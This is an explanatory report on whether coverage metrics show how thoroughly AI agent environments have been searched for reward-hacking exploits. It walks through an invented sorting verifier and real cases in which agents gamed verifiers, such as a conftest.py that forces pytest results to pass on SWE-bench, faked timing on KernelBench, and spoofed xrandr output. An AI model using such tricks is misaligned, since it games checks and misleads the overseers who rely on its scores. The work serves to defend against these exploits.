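# Coverage metrics and the search for exploits in AI environments

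## Environment exploits and what coverage is meant to measure

An AI agent is a system, now usually built on a large language model, that works through a task by running commands, editing files, calling other programs and reading the results. Developers train and test agents in environments. An environment consists of a written task instruction, a workspace in which the agent acts, and a verifier, which is the program, test suite or judge that turns the agent's result into a reward or score. Training by reinforcement learning makes actions that earned a high reward more likely. In testing, people read the score as a measure of what the agent can do.

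Agents can sometimes earn the reward without doing what the instruction describes. A way of doing this is called an exploit, and a task counts as hackable once someone has shown that at least one exploit works on it. Developers therefore search an environment for exploits before relying on it, and then want to report how thorough the search was. Most of the measures they can use come from software testing, where they are called coverage.

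### The gap between the design and the program

Exploits are hard to list because the formal description of an environment does not include what the designer wanted. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) defines an environment as E = (O, A, T, R). O is the set of observations the agent can receive, and A is the set of actions it can take. The transition function T maps the current observation and action to the next observation, and the reward function R maps the same pair to a number. Two designers with different aims could build the same E, and a sequence of actions could then be an exploit for one designer and an ordinary solution for the other. Finding exploits therefore requires comparing R with the designer's intention, which may be in the instruction, in a reference solution or only in the designer's head.

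An exploit exists, then, because the environment differs from what its designer believes it to be. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, written by Hamin and Edelman for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, similarly defines evaluation cheating as a model's use of a gap between what a task is intended to measure and its implementation. In one of CAISI's examples, the evaluator wants the agent to fix a reported fault in some software, but the grading program only tests whether the code passes its unit tests (small automatic checks of single functions). OpenAI's model o4-mini had to repair a bug that made an assertion fail (an assertion is a line that halts the program when some condition does not hold). The model turned the assertion into a comment, so that it no longer ran, and the tests passed.

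This definition does not depend on whether the model intended to cheat. NIST's *Background* states that only the evaluator's intent matters for the validity of a measurement, and that a solution can be illegitimate even if the prompt contained no rule against it. Evaluators therefore don't have to infer the model's intent, but they must be able to tell an exploit from an unusual correct solution. For bug-fixing tasks, Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, runs each passing patch against the reference fix, called the "gold patch", and counts it as an exploit only if the two behave differently. This comparison was necessary because, when Rajan told a model to cheat and did not show it the gold patch, 31% of the supposed exploits that passed the tests were the correct fix.

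### An invented example: the sorting task

The following task is invented. An agent finds a file with a list of whole numbers in its workspace and must write a sorted copy to an output file. The agent can write to every file in the workspace. When it stops, an outer program starts the verifier in that same workspace, using the Python interpreter (the program that executes Python code) installed there, and takes the number that comes back as the reward. The core of the verifier is this function:

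```
def score(input_path, output_path):
    n = len(read_numbers(input_path))
    if not exists(output_path):
        return 0
    out = read_numbers(output_path)
    if len(out) != n:
        return 0
    for i in range(n - 1):
        if out[i] > out[i + 1]:
            return 0
    return 1
```

The function takes the length n from the input file, then checks that the output exists, has n entries and never decreases. For the input 7, 3, 9, 3, an honest agent writes 3, 3, 7, 9 and receives 1. A designer could easily think it tests for sorting.

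Three exploits work against the verifier. First, the agent can output n zeros. This list has the right length and never decreases, and the verifier doesn't compare its numbers with those in the input. Second, the agent can empty the input file and submit an empty output. Then n is 0, the lengths match, the loop has nothing to check, and the function returns 1. Third, the agent can alter the interpreter, for instance by replacing it with a short script that returns 1 for any program, so that none of the verifier's code runs even though its source is unchanged.

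An exploit route is the mechanism an exploit relies on. These three routes are independent in that closing one can leave the others open. If the designer adds a comparison of the numbers in the two files, zeros no longer work on the original input, but two empty files contain the same numbers, so the second exploit still earns the reward. Storing a copy of the input outside the agent's reach closes that route too. The altered interpreter still works after both repairs, and blocking it requires moving the verifier to a machine the agent cannot access, or something equivalent.

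Similar exploits have occurred in practice. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects anecdotes from researchers who evolved programs by selecting on a numerical score. In one, a system called GenProg had to repair a faulty sorting program, and the tests checked whether the output was in order. GenProg made the program always return an empty list, which passed because an empty list has nothing out of order. In another, the score depended on how closely a program's output matched target files. One evolved program deleted those files, which gave it and all the other programs perfect scores. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports a case similar to the interpreter exploit, in which an attacking agent replaced a comparison function that the test suite used from NumPy, a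 numerical library, with one that did nothing.

Zeng and colleagues also give a real task with several routes. The agent had to configure a virtual display so that a standard command, xrandr, would list three screen resolutions. Agents passed by building empty software packages under the required names, by launching a dummy process that looked like the display server, and by replacing xrandr with a script that printed the three resolutions. Zeng and colleagues use "exploit" for the mechanism itself, which this report calls the exploit route. Their formal model of an environment adds one part to the usual ones, an output specification, which lists the files that pass from the agent's workspace to the verifier. This addition helps explain the sorting task, where the second and third routes are open because there is no such boundary between the workspace and the verifier.

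### Who or what does the searching

A searcher is anything that looks for exploits. It can be a person with a checklist or a fuzzer, which is a program that generates many inputs and records how the software under test responds. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) applies a fuzzer directly to verifiers so that developers learn of defects before any model trains on them. The paper treats these loopholes as ordinary implementation defects, which describes the missing comparison in the sorting task well, and the altered interpreter less obviously. A language model instructed to cheat can also be a searcher. BenchJack, the system in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026), uses a coding agent that maps how a benchmark is scored, scans it for flaws, and then constructs exploits to confirm them.

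Training also acts as a persistent search for exploits, because it reinforces whatever earns reward. In *Avalon-M1* (2026), a system of cooperating agents, the developers audited the environments before training and kept finding and fixing exploits throughout the run. When they fixed one exploit, the agents often moved to another.

An attack is verifier-aware if the searcher can read the verifier's source code and blind if it can't. In the sorting task, a verifier-aware searcher would quickly notice the missing comparison, while a blind one would have to guess that zeros might pass. Zeng and colleagues give a weaker model the source code while it searches for flaws, to compensate for the greater skill of the models that will later attack the repaired environment.

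The attack success rate also depends on whether it is counted per trial or per task. The per-trial rate is the share of attempts that succeed, and the per-task rate is the share of tasks on which at least one attempt succeeds. If a searcher makes three attempts on each of ten tasks and succeeds once on every task, the per-trial rate is 33% and the per-task rate is 100%.

### Coverage and its denominators

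People usually quote a coverage figure after a search to show how much of what could go wrong the search has examined. A count of the exploits found can't show this without the total number in the environment. If a week of attacks turns up six exploits, the search is complete if the environment contained six, but nine tenths remain if it contained sixty.

ISTQB's *Standard glossary of terms used in Software Testing*, the vocabulary of an international certification body for testers, defines coverage as the degree to which a test suite has exercised "specified coverage items", expressed as a percentage. Somebody must therefore list the items, or at least write a rule for generating them, to provide the denominator. For exploit searches, at least three different lists could serve this purpose, and they are easy to confuse.

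One is the code that exists. The function above has ten statements in its body, and a tool can count them and record which ones ran. The designer still has to choose which code to include (the function, its helpers, the interpreter), but that choice determines the total number of statements.

Another is the set of situations that can be reached. Even for code, this number is different and much harder to determine, since some statements may be impossible to execute. A statement can run only if the conditions in front of it can hold, and no general procedure can decide that for every program. *Bounding Random Test Set Size with Computational Learning Theory* (2024) lists this undecidability among the standing criticisms of code coverage. Analyzing the source without running it can give an upper bound, but Liyanage, Attanayake and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum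 Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing*, say such bounds are often highly inaccurate and consider the true maximum impossible to establish except for trivial programs.

Situations are harder to count in an agent's workspace, because each one includes the contents of files, the running processes and the installed software. If the sorting task is restricted to lists of four digits, there are 10,000 possible outputs. If the agent can also rewrite the input file, again with four digits, there are 100 million possible pairs of input and output. If it can install programs, the number has no useful limit. One can group situations into a manageable number of classes and count those, but the count will depend on the grouping.

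The denominator people care about is the set of exploits that would work, but no list of these exists. An exploit is defined by a mismatch with somebody's intention, and a designer who could list the mismatches would have removed them. Roth and colleagues have a known list only because they planted the flaws themselves, and it omits any flaws they did not plant.

It is also unclear what should count as one exploit. Of the 10,000 four-digit outputs, 715 have digits that never decrease, so for any input the verifier accepts one correct answer and 714 wrong ones. These are 714 exploits if we count outputs, but only one if we count routes, because a single added comparison would reject them all. A searcher that tried 700 of the 714 could claim to have covered 98% of them, but it would have learned no more than it did from the first, and it would not have discovered that it could empty the input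 file or alter the interpreter.

The number of exploits found depends heavily on the searcher, even when the environment and the intention are fixed and the same exploits would work for anyone. When Rajan replaced one attacking model with a stronger one, the share of tasks found hackable in the same set of 49 rose from 22.4% to 57.8%. The tests had not changed, so the additional exploits were already there during the first search. Rajan concludes that a hackability rate describes the tests and the attacker together, and that anyone publishing one should name the attacker. The same seems right for a coverage figure, at least when readers will take it as evidence about exploits and not just about which lines ran.

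The number of remaining exploits now matters in practice because agents have tools that let them find loopholes during ordinary use. NIST notes that an agent able to write and execute code has many new ways to solve a task that the evaluator did not intend. In late 2025 CAISI searched its own past evaluation logs, using a language model to screen them and people to confirm the successful cases. On its internal version of CVE-Bench, where an agent must attack a server through a specified vulnerability, at least 4.8% of the logs contained a success due to cheating; several models had flooded the server until it stopped responding. The lower bounds for two other benchmarks were between 0.1% and 0.3%, but unsuccessful attempts were much more common, and all the models CAISI examined on the security benchmark Cybench had tried at least once to guess the secret answer. CAISI's *Practices for detecting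 and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends closing such loopholes but warns that no single fix suits every benchmark and that new models might find new ways to cheat. In training, exploits can affect a model's behaviour as well as its score. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that environments that are open to cheating, or impossible to solve without it, contribute disproportionately to misaligned behaviour in its models. During a month-long freeze that spring, the company flagged more than 10% of the environments in its production mix for reward hacking, broken tasks or misconfiguration.

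## Code coverage, and why fully covered code can still be exploited

Code coverage measures how much of a program's code runs during a set of tests. A tool can count that code exactly, so a verifier's coverage is easy to measure. However, coverage can reach 100% while every exploit in the environment still works.

### How tools measure coverage

A coverage tool first instruments the program, which means it inserts small recording instructions at many points in the code, often during compilation. Whenever the program reaches one of these points, the instruction there sets a mark or adds one to a counter. After the tests, the tool calculates coverage by dividing the number of points reached by the total number of points.

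FuzzBench, Google's platform for comparing fuzzers, measures coverage with the Clang compiler's coverage functions. *On the Reliability of Coverage-Based Fuzzer Benchmarking* (Böhme, Szekeres and Metzman, 2022) explains that it does this every 15 minutes, on a separate machine from the one that runs the fuzzer. The fuzzer AFL keeps its own, rougher record of coverage in a fixed-size table, with an entry for each pair of consecutive conditional jumps the program makes. When an input fills a new entry, the program has done something new, so AFL keeps that input as a starting point for others.

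Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, define statement coverage as the fraction of executable statements that the tests run. Decision coverage, usually called branch coverage, is the fraction of branches that the tests take. When an "if" has no "else", a test that makes the condition true runs every statement, but a second test is needed to cover the false branch. Full statement coverage therefore doesn't guarantee full branch coverage, although full branch coverage does guarantee full statement coverage.

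Modified condition coverage is stricter. It requires a test for every combination of true and false among the conditions in a decision. The decision "the file exists and is not empty" has two conditions, so it needs four tests, and a decision with n conditions needs 2ⁿ. Few developers use this criterion, but Inozemtseva and Holmes note that the US aviation standard DO-178B requires a similar one for the most critical aircraft software. Path coverage counts routes through the code from start to finish.

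### Four tests that cover the whole sorting verifier

The function body in the sorting task has ten statements. Three of them are "if" statements, which gives six branch outcomes. Suppose the designer runs four tests on the input 7, 3, 9, 3, with no output file, an output of the wrong length, an unsorted output and a correct output.

| Output submitted | Reward | Statements run so far | Branch outcomes seen so far |
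|---|---|---|---|
| No file | 0 | 3 of 10 | 1 of 6 |
| 3, 3, 7 | 0 | 6 of 10 | 3 of 6 |
| 9, 7, 3, 3 | 0 | 9 of 10 | 5 of 6 |
| 3, 3, 7, 9 | 1 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 6 |

All four rewards are correct, and both figures reach 100%. Some tools also count two outcomes for the loop (making another pass and leaving), and the four tests cover those too. Each "if" contains a single condition, so the tests also satisfy modified condition coverage.

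All the exploits remain possible even when the code is fully covered. When an agent submits four zeros, the function runs the same statements, in the same order and the same number of times, as it does for the correct output (3, 3, 7, 9), so a record of executed code is identical for both. Path coverage wouldn't distinguish them either, since the correct output has already covered that path.

Emptying both files produces a new path, because n is then 0 and the loop makes no passes. To cover every path, a tester would have to write a test that skips the loop. But the tester could do that by submitting a correct list with one number, which also skips the loop, and never learn that an agent can empty the input file.

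The altered interpreter returns 1 without running any of the ten statements. The designer's coverage report is still an accurate record of the four tests, but it contains no information about what the agent did.

### Why nobody covers every path

Unlike branch coverage, path coverage tracks combinations of branch outcomes. Full path coverage is hard to reach because there can be so many paths. A program with k "if" statements in a row, whose outcomes are independent of each other, has 2k branch outcomes and 2ᵏ paths. With 20 such statements, there are 40 outcomes and 1,048,576 paths.

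Two tests can cover all 40 outcomes, one with every condition true and one with every condition false. Together they take 2 of the 1,048,576 paths, or about 0.0002%. Neither test would trigger a fault that appears only when the third condition is true and the seventeenth is false. At a thousand tests a second, testing every path would take under 18 minutes with 20 conditions and about 35 years with 40.

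Loops add further paths, since each number of passes is a separate path. For a list of n numbers (n at least 1), the sorting verifier has n + 2 paths: two early exits, one exit for each neighbouring pair that could be the first out of order, and the path on which no pair is out of order. The list can be any length, so there is no total number of paths from which to calculate a coverage percentage.

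Fuzzing researchers often report a count of distinct paths instead of a percentage. Böhme and colleagues tested how well comparing two fuzzers by this count agrees with comparing them by the bugs they find. The agreement was so poor that they suggest abandoning the measure.

### Does higher coverage mean fewer missed bugs?

Software testing researchers have long disagreed about whether coverage predicts fault detection, and much of the disagreement is about the size of the test suite. Adding tests usually raises coverage and also gives the suite more chances to catch a fault, so coverage and fault detection can rise together even if higher coverage does not itself help detect faults.

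Inozemtseva and Holmes tried to separate the effect of coverage from the effect of suite size. They built 31,000 test suites by drawing random subsets of the developers' own tests for five open-source Java systems, the largest with 724,000 lines of code. They made 1,000 suites of 3 tests, 1,000 of 10, 1,000 of 30 and so on. They measured how well each suite detects faults by running it on mutants, which are copies of the program with one small deliberate change each, such as a reversed condition. A suite "kills" a mutant if at least one of its tests fails on that mutant.

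They then compared the suites' ranking by coverage with their ranking by mutants killed, using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated. When they ignored suite size, τ for statement coverage was between 0.81 and 0.95 in all five systems. Among suites of equal size, it was always lower. For Joda Time, a library for dates and times, it dropped from about 0.85 to essentially zero. For Apache POI, a library that handles Microsoft documents, it dropped from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85, so coverage was still informative there.

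Inozemtseva and Holmes also measured how well a suite tests the code it covers, which is closer to the question about verifiers. They divided the number of mutants the suite killed by the number in the lines it ran. When they held suite size fixed, this score mostly had a low correlation with coverage. In the database HSQLDB, the correlation was negative (−0.35) even when they didn't control for size, because the suites with more coverage ran a lot of code but killed few of the mutants in it. Stricter coverage criteria made little difference, since statement, decision and modified condition coverage ranked the suites almost identically (τ of 0.91 or 0.92 between them).

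Inozemtseva and Holmes's study probably overstates the share of faults that the tests catch. Some mutants behave exactly like the original program, so no test can detect them. Nobody can identify these mutants automatically, so the study assumed that every mutant the developers' full suite missed was one of them and excluded it from the score. This removed up to 35% of the mutants in a system, including any real faults that the full suite missed. Such faults are the closest counterpart to an exploit in a verifier whose tests all pass.

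At the same conference, *Code coverage for suite evaluation by developers* (Gopinath, Jensen and Groce, 2014) reported what looked like the opposite result. It argued that developers usually want to judge the one test suite they have, and rarely compare thousands of suites for one program. The study therefore compared suites across many open-source projects. It found that statement coverage best predicted how well a suite killed mutants, ahead of block, branch and path coverage, and that adding suite size did not improve the statistical model. *Should We Use Mutation Score Instead of Coverage for Measuring Test Suite* (2015), a reply to the online debate that followed, pointed out that Inozemtseva and Holmes had also found a strong relation between raw coverage and mutants killed.

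Gopinath and Holmes later worked with Chen and others on *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size* (2020), which argues against holding suite size fixed when measuring how coverage relates to fault detection. Size and coverage are so closely tied that fixing size leaves coverage little room to vary, which shrinks its correlation with fault detection whatever the true cause is. Developers also write tests to exercise a feature or catch a known fault, and the size of the suite follows from that rather than from drawing a set number of tests at random.

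Their own experiment used 231 real faults from Defects4J, a collection of bugs in Java programs. For each fault, they built test sets by picking tests at random and adding each one only if it covered something new, and they repeated this 100 times. On average, these sets were more likely to detect the fault than random sets of the same size. Until the sets reached full coverage, they were also at least as good as sets built to kill mutants. After that, coverage could no longer guide the choice of tests, while mutants still led to new tests that found more faults.

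Chen and colleagues also took test sets that detected a fault and reduced their size while keeping full coverage. Many of the smaller sets no longer detected the fault. This result seems the most relevant to anyone reading a coverage figure at the end of a search, because it shows that two test sets with 100% coverage can differ a great deal in which faults they detect. Coverage is still a decent guide to which test to write next.

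### Fuzzers that cover more and fuzzers that find more

The Java studies used tests that people had written. Böhme and colleagues asked the same question about fuzzers, which are closer to a searcher in an environment because they generate their own attempts. They ran 10 fuzzers on 24 C programs, with 20 campaigns of 23 hours for each fuzzer on each program, which took about 13 years of processor time in total. They planted no bugs. Software and then two engineers reduced the resulting 341,595 bug reports to 235 distinct bugs. The fuzzers found no bugs in 7 of the 24 programs.

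On the programs with bugs, coverage and the number of bugs found had an average rank correlation of about 0.91. But when Böhme and colleagues ranked the ten fuzzers by coverage and by bugs found, the correlation between the two rankings was only about 0.5. The fuzzer that covered the most code was often not the one that found the most bugs. When two fuzzers differed significantly on both measures, the share of programs on which the one with more coverage found fewer bugs was usually 10% to 20%. This share fell to about 4% only for pairs that differed very clearly in both branches covered and bugs found.

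The two results are compatible because they describe different comparisons. The 0.91 correlation was measured over the course of a campaign. The numbers of branches covered and bugs found can't decrease during a campaign, so a high correlation is not very surprising. The figure of 0.5 comes from comparing different fuzzers after the same number of hours, which is the comparison people need when choosing between searchers.

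Bugs also kept turning up after coverage had nearly stopped rising. In most programs, the fuzzers took at most 15 minutes to reach more than half of the branches they eventually covered. Böhme and colleagues cite an earlier study of random testing by Wei, Meyer and Oriol, in which more than half of the bugs appeared during the last two thirds of the campaign, while branch coverage rose only from 90% to 94%. Later inputs ran code that earlier inputs had already covered, but with values that made it fail.

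*In Bugs We Trust?*, a 2026 paper by Madadi, Lee and colleagues, gave a reason to think better of coverage. They suspected that ranking fuzzers by the bugs they find was itself unreliable, since bugs are rare and a few lucky finds can move a fuzzer several places. To test this, they split a set of programs at random into two halves, ranked the fuzzers on each half, and measured how well the two rankings agreed, averaging over up to 10,000 splits. On the FuzzBench programs, the average agreement was 0.84 for rankings by coverage and only 0.37 for rankings by bugs. On Magma, a collection built around 138 known bugs, the figures were 0.78 and 0.60.

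They then ranked the fuzzers by coverage on one half and by bugs on the other. On FuzzBench the agreement was 0.63, and the coverage ranking predicted the bug ranking better than a separate count of bugs did. On Magma, coverage and the separate bug count predicted it equally well. This makes the 2022 result, which Böhme also worked on, weaker evidence against coverage, because some of the disagreement between the coverage and bug rankings was noise in the bug counts.

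Madadi and colleagues restore the case for using coverage to compare fuzzers, but their result doesn't help to estimate how many bugs remain after the best fuzzer has finished. Even for comparisons, a single coverage number can hide large differences. *SBFT Tool Competition 2025 Fuzzing Track* (2025) observes that two fuzzers can cover the same number of edges (steps from one piece of code to the next) and have hardly any in common. It therefore ranks fuzzers by how new their edges are and how reliably they reach them.

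A larger obstacle to applying these correlations to verifiers is that exploits don't produce the signals that all these studies used to recognise faults. Böhme and colleagues ran their programs with AddressSanitizer, a tool that reports illegal uses of memory, and the Java studies counted failing tests. When the sorting verifier accepts four zeros, it doesn't crash, and it does exactly what its code says. A fuzzer that fed it random lists could cover every branch, earn the reward for wrong answers thousands of times, and report no fault. To detect the exploit, the fuzzer would need an independent way to tell right answers from wrong ones, such as a trusted sorting program. Without one, higher coverage gives no reason to expect it to reveal more exploits.

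### What uncovered code shows

The argument for still measuring coverage is that tests can't find a fault in code they never run, which both sides of the dispute accept. If the designer of the sorting verifier had tried only the correct output, a coverage report would show 7 of 10 statements covered, with all three lines that return 0 missing. There would be no evidence that the verifier rejects anything. Inozemtseva and Holmes recommend using coverage to find the under-tested parts of a program and advise against using it as a target.

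*Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) describes a harmful verifier repair that went undetected because the test never ran the affected path. In the paper's system, one model attacks a verifier, another repairs it, and an honest solution must still pass after each repair. On KernelBench, where agents write fast programs for graphics processors, the honest solution was the benchmark's reference solution, chosen because it took few resources to run. One repair blocked the real exploits but also a legitimate PyTorch function that compiles code written inside a Python program. The check still passed because the reference solution never called that function.

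A line that no test has run is a known gap that needs a test. But code can still be wrong after a test has run it, and the exploits that agents have found in real environments show several ways this happens.

### A missing check has no line to cover

The simplest reason fully covered code can still be exploited is that a necessary check is missing. The sorting verifier never compares the output's numbers with the input's, and statement coverage doesn't reveal the omission because it measures only code that exists. Mutation testing has the same limit when its mutants are made from the existing code.

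Repairing the verifier can lower its coverage. Suppose the designer adds a comparison just before the last line, returning 0 if the two lists contain different numbers. The function now has twelve statements and eight branch outcomes, and the original four tests cover eleven of the statements and seven of the outcomes. Branch coverage falls from 100% to 87.5%, although the repaired verifier rejects the zeros and the old one did not.

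Zeng and colleagues describe a real case from an audit in which three frontier models attacked 1,860 tasks without seeing the verifiers. An agent had to capture an application's network traffic and report the endpoints, the addresses that the application contacted. Instead, it copied them from the application's source code. The verifier checked only whether the reported endpoints were correct, and they were. It had no code to check whether the agent had captured any traffic, so its designer could have tested every line without noticing the omission.

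In another task from that audit, the agent had to write a script that judges the health of disks from their SMART data, which drives record about their own condition. Its script ignored the data and gave fixed verdicts based on names such as "healthy_ssd" and "failing_hdd". Testing a failing disk with a neutral name would have exposed this. But that test could have run exactly the same lines of the verifier, so a coverage report would not have shown that it was missing.

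### Covered checks that accept the wrong result

Sometimes a check runs and returns both of its outcomes during testing but still accepts more than it should. Zeng and colleagues report a task in which a service on a Linux machine had to wait for a folder to become available before starting. Systemd, the program that manages such services, enforces this wait if the service's configuration contains a particular directive. The agent added the directive as a comment, which systemd ignores, so the boot order did not change. The verifier searched the file for the directive's text, found it and passed the agent.

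Two tests, one with the directive and one without, would cover both outcomes of that search. Branch coverage requires only one example of each outcome, and the commented line takes the same branch as the real directive. The two tests would therefore miss the exploit, which depends on the difference between the commented line and the real directive.

A task about copying a disk image went wrong in a similar way. The agent replaced the copying script with a command that creates a hard link, which is a second name for the same stored file. The verifier checked that the new file existed and that its bytes matched the original's. The hard link passed both checks even though nothing had been copied, so any later change made to the original in place would also change the supposed copy. Comparing the contents in more detail would not have helped, because both names referred to the same file. The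 verifier needed to check whether the two names pointed to separate storage.

The third example is a script that had to run under dash, a simple command interpreter, but used features that only bash, a larger interpreter, supports. The agent left those features in and added a few words at the top to restart the script under bash. The verifier checked only the output and the exit code, and both were correct. A user who only wants the output might call this a solution, but the instruction asked for a script that works in dash.

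Designers can search for such gaps by deliberately damaging a correct result and checking that the verifier rejects it. They have to think about wrong results to do this, which measuring line coverage does not require.

### Exploits through files nobody measured

Someone has to choose which files a coverage tool will count before it can report a percentage. Agents can work outside those files and create new ones.

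SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark, gives an agent the description of a real software fault and grades the agent's changes by running the project's tests. It applies the changes and runs the tests in the same container (an isolated workspace). Before running the tests, it restores the known test files, so an agent gains nothing by editing those. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* explains that SWE-bench does not remove other files the agent has added.

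PyTest, the program that runs the tests, automatically loads a file named conftest.py if it finds one in the project's main folder. This file can register functions that PyTest calls at set moments, such as when it reports a result. An agent can add a nine-line conftest.py that changes every reported outcome to a pass. The tests still run, and the faulty code still fails them, but SWE-bench scores the agent from the altered reports. The agent can pass almost every task in the benchmark this way without fixing anything.

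A coverage report on the grading code could show full coverage even during the exploit, because the code that restores the files, starts PyTest and reads the results runs as intended. The lines that determine the score are in a file that did not exist when anyone measured coverage. A coverage tool run on the project's own code during the exploit would also record ordinary test runs.

KernelBench had a smaller version of this problem. Its verifier times each submitted program with a standard Python clock function. Zhong and colleagues point out that a submission can replace this function with one that always returns zero, which makes the verifier compute an infinite speed-up. Every run covers the line that calls the clock function. The function itself is part of Python, and few people would think to list it among the verifier's files.

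The virtual display task described earlier, number 1219 in a large collection of automatically generated terminal tasks called SETA, shows how many such dependencies a single task can have. Each of its three routes falsifies a different source of evidence. The empty packages falsify the system's list of installed software. The dummy process falsifies the list of running processes, with the help of marker files that make the startup script appear to have succeeded. The replaced xrandr command falsifies the list of resolutions. An honest solution makes all three lists accurate, so a designer who tests the verifier with an honest solution and an untouched machine sees it accept the first and reject the second. Those two tests could well cover both outcomes of every check without revealing any of the three routes. Zhong and colleagues note that confirming xrandr is the genuine program leaves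 the other routes open.

The paper by Zhong and colleagues describes the three routes for this task in two ways. A figure lists the three above, but the main text lists a faked program, overwritten test files and hard-coded output, which is at best a different way of dividing them up. A count of routes "covered" therefore needs a stated rule for telling routes apart.

### Harmless parts that combine

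In the remaining cases, no single line or file is at fault. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* gives internet access as an example. It is harmless in a task when nothing online helps the agent cheat, but it can open an exploit if, for example, the answers are on a public page. Testing the network connection and the grading code separately would not reveal the exploit.

KernelBench task 046 has a subtler flaw, which comes from combining three features that are each reasonable on their own. The verifier computes the speed-up by dividing the reference program's running time by the submission's. It runs both programs in one Python process, and Python lets any program list the objects in its memory. An attacking model used that list to find the reference program and made it do pointless work before each timed run. This slowed the reference so much that the verifier reported a speed-up of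 93,862 times.

This exploit was also hard to find without the source code. Zhong and colleagues report that none of 49 blind attempts on the task discovered it, while attackers who could read the verifier used it successfully twice. Both groups faced the same verifier code, and every attempt that reached the timing stage ran the same division, so a blind search could have covered that line 49 times without finding the exploit.

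Zeng and colleagues followed one chain of this kind through several repairs. The task was to correct a calculation in Astropy, a Python library for astronomers. Their system had already moved the grading to a fresh container, but it copied the agent's whole project folder there, so the agent's own tests could replace the real ones. The repairing model restricted the copy to the one file that needed changing and added tests that the agent could not edit.

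The tests still had to load the agent's file to check it, and in Python a loaded file can alter other parts of the program. The attacker used this to disable the NumPy comparison function, as described earlier. Every test still ran, including the line that called the comparison, so statement coverage of the tests would not have changed. When the repairing model wrote its own comparison function, the attacker's file traced which code was calling it and overwrote that function too. The repairing model then put the comparisons directly into the tests. Further attacks made up answers for the particular test cases, skipped tests or ended the program early, and the repairing model had to block each one.

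For comparison, Zeng and colleagues made a version of the same verifier with a single round of repair, based on attacks collected beforehand. It had new tests that the agent couldn't edit, but these still called the NumPy function. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which could see the source code, beat that version in all three attempts and the repeatedly repaired version in none of three. Three attempts are few, but the two verifiers differ in a way that line coverage would miss. Line coverage records that a comparison ran but doesn't record the state of the program at that moment, which is one reason some tests of computer games record the states a player reaches as well as the lines that run.

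## State coverage and the choice of what counts as a state

State coverage measures how many of an environment's possible states a search has reached. A state is a full description of the environment at one moment, including its files and running processes. Almost every attempt produces a slightly different state, so testers use a state abstraction, a rule that groups states into cells and treats the states in each cell as the same. State coverage is then the number of cells the search has visited divided by the number it could reach.

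State coverage depends on the rule for what counts as a state, and testers have a lot of freedom in choosing that rule. Two people using different rules can watch the same search and correctly report 100% coverage and a tiny fraction of 1%.

### How quickly cells multiply

When numbers such as positions and speeds describe the environment, the usual rule is binning, which divides each variable's range into intervals. Ten variables with 10 bins each give 10 billion cells. A search that reached a new cell every millisecond would need about 116 days to visit them all. With 5 bins per variable it would need under three hours, and with 100 it would need about three billion years.

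Looking at only a few variables at a time reduces the number of cells. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), a survey, describes a measure that can count cells for single variables, pairs or larger groups. Ten variables form 45 pairs, and each pair has 100 cells, so there are 4,500 cells instead of 10 billion. But a search could visit all 4,500 and still miss a flaw that needs particular values of three variables at once.

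Some cells in a grid may be impossible to reach, such as those that place a car inside a solid wall. Dividing by the total number of cells then understates coverage, but the number of reachable cells is usually unknown because finding it would take an infeasible exhaustive search. Statistical estimates of that number need their own assumptions. Kusari (2020), in *Assessing and Accelerating Coverage in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, uses the term "pseudo-coverage" for measures where more is better but no exact upper limit exists. Kusari's measure compresses the states to two dimensions and lays a grid over the area they occupy. The size of the grid depends on the states seen so far, so a search that stays in a small part of the environment could still score high.

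*AgentAssay* (2026), a testing method for language-model agents, avoids the denominator by calculating coverage as C = 1 − e^(−n/λ), where n is the number of distinct cells seen and λ is the number the tester expects for that kind of agent, based on earlier measurements. Coverage under this formula never reaches 100%. If λ is 100, the first 50 cells give 39% coverage and the next 50 raise it to 63%. If λ is 1,000, the same 100 cells give less than 10%, so the percentage means little unless the tester also reports λ.

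### Five cells for the sorting task

The sorting verifier checks whether the output file exists, whether it has the right length and whether its numbers never decrease. If there is no file, the other two checks don't apply. If there is one, they can come out in four ways, so the verifier's own checks define five cells. For the input 7, 3, 9, 3, they are:

| Cell | Example | Reward |
|---|---|---|
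| No output file | (none) | 0 |
| Wrong length, never decreases | 3, 3, 7 | 0 |
| Wrong length, decreases somewhere | 9, 3, 7 | 0 |
| Right length, decreases somewhere | 9, 7, 3, 3 | 0 |
| Right length, never decreases | 3, 3, 7, 9 | 1 |

The four tests that gave full branch coverage visit only four of these cells, because none submits a list that is both too short and out of order. State coverage therefore needs a fifth test here to reach 100%.

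However, an output of four zeros also has the right length and never decreases, so it falls in the same cell as the correct answer. Putting states that differ in an important way in the same cell is called aliasing. Emptying both files also leads to that cell. With the altered interpreter, the agent can earn the reward in any of the five cells, even with no output file. A log that recorded the reward next to the cell would show the contradiction, provided the agent couldn't change the log.

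Smaller cells can separate the zeros from the honest answer. But if every output has its own cell, outputs made of four 32-bit numbers require 2¹²⁸ cells, or about 3 × 10³⁸, and no search could cover more than a negligible fraction of them.

A middle course is to extend the five-cell rule to also record whether the output contains the same numbers as the input. This gives nine combinations. Two of them can't occur while the input file is intact, because a list of the wrong length can't contain exactly the same numbers. A search that visits the other seven has covered every reachable combination, but its coverage would be 78% if the tester divided by nine.

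This abstraction puts the zeros in their own cell, but a designer who had thought of comparing the numbers could have added the comparison to the verifier instead. Designers can most easily choose the features that separate an exploit from an honest solution once someone has found the exploit.

### How searchers look for new states

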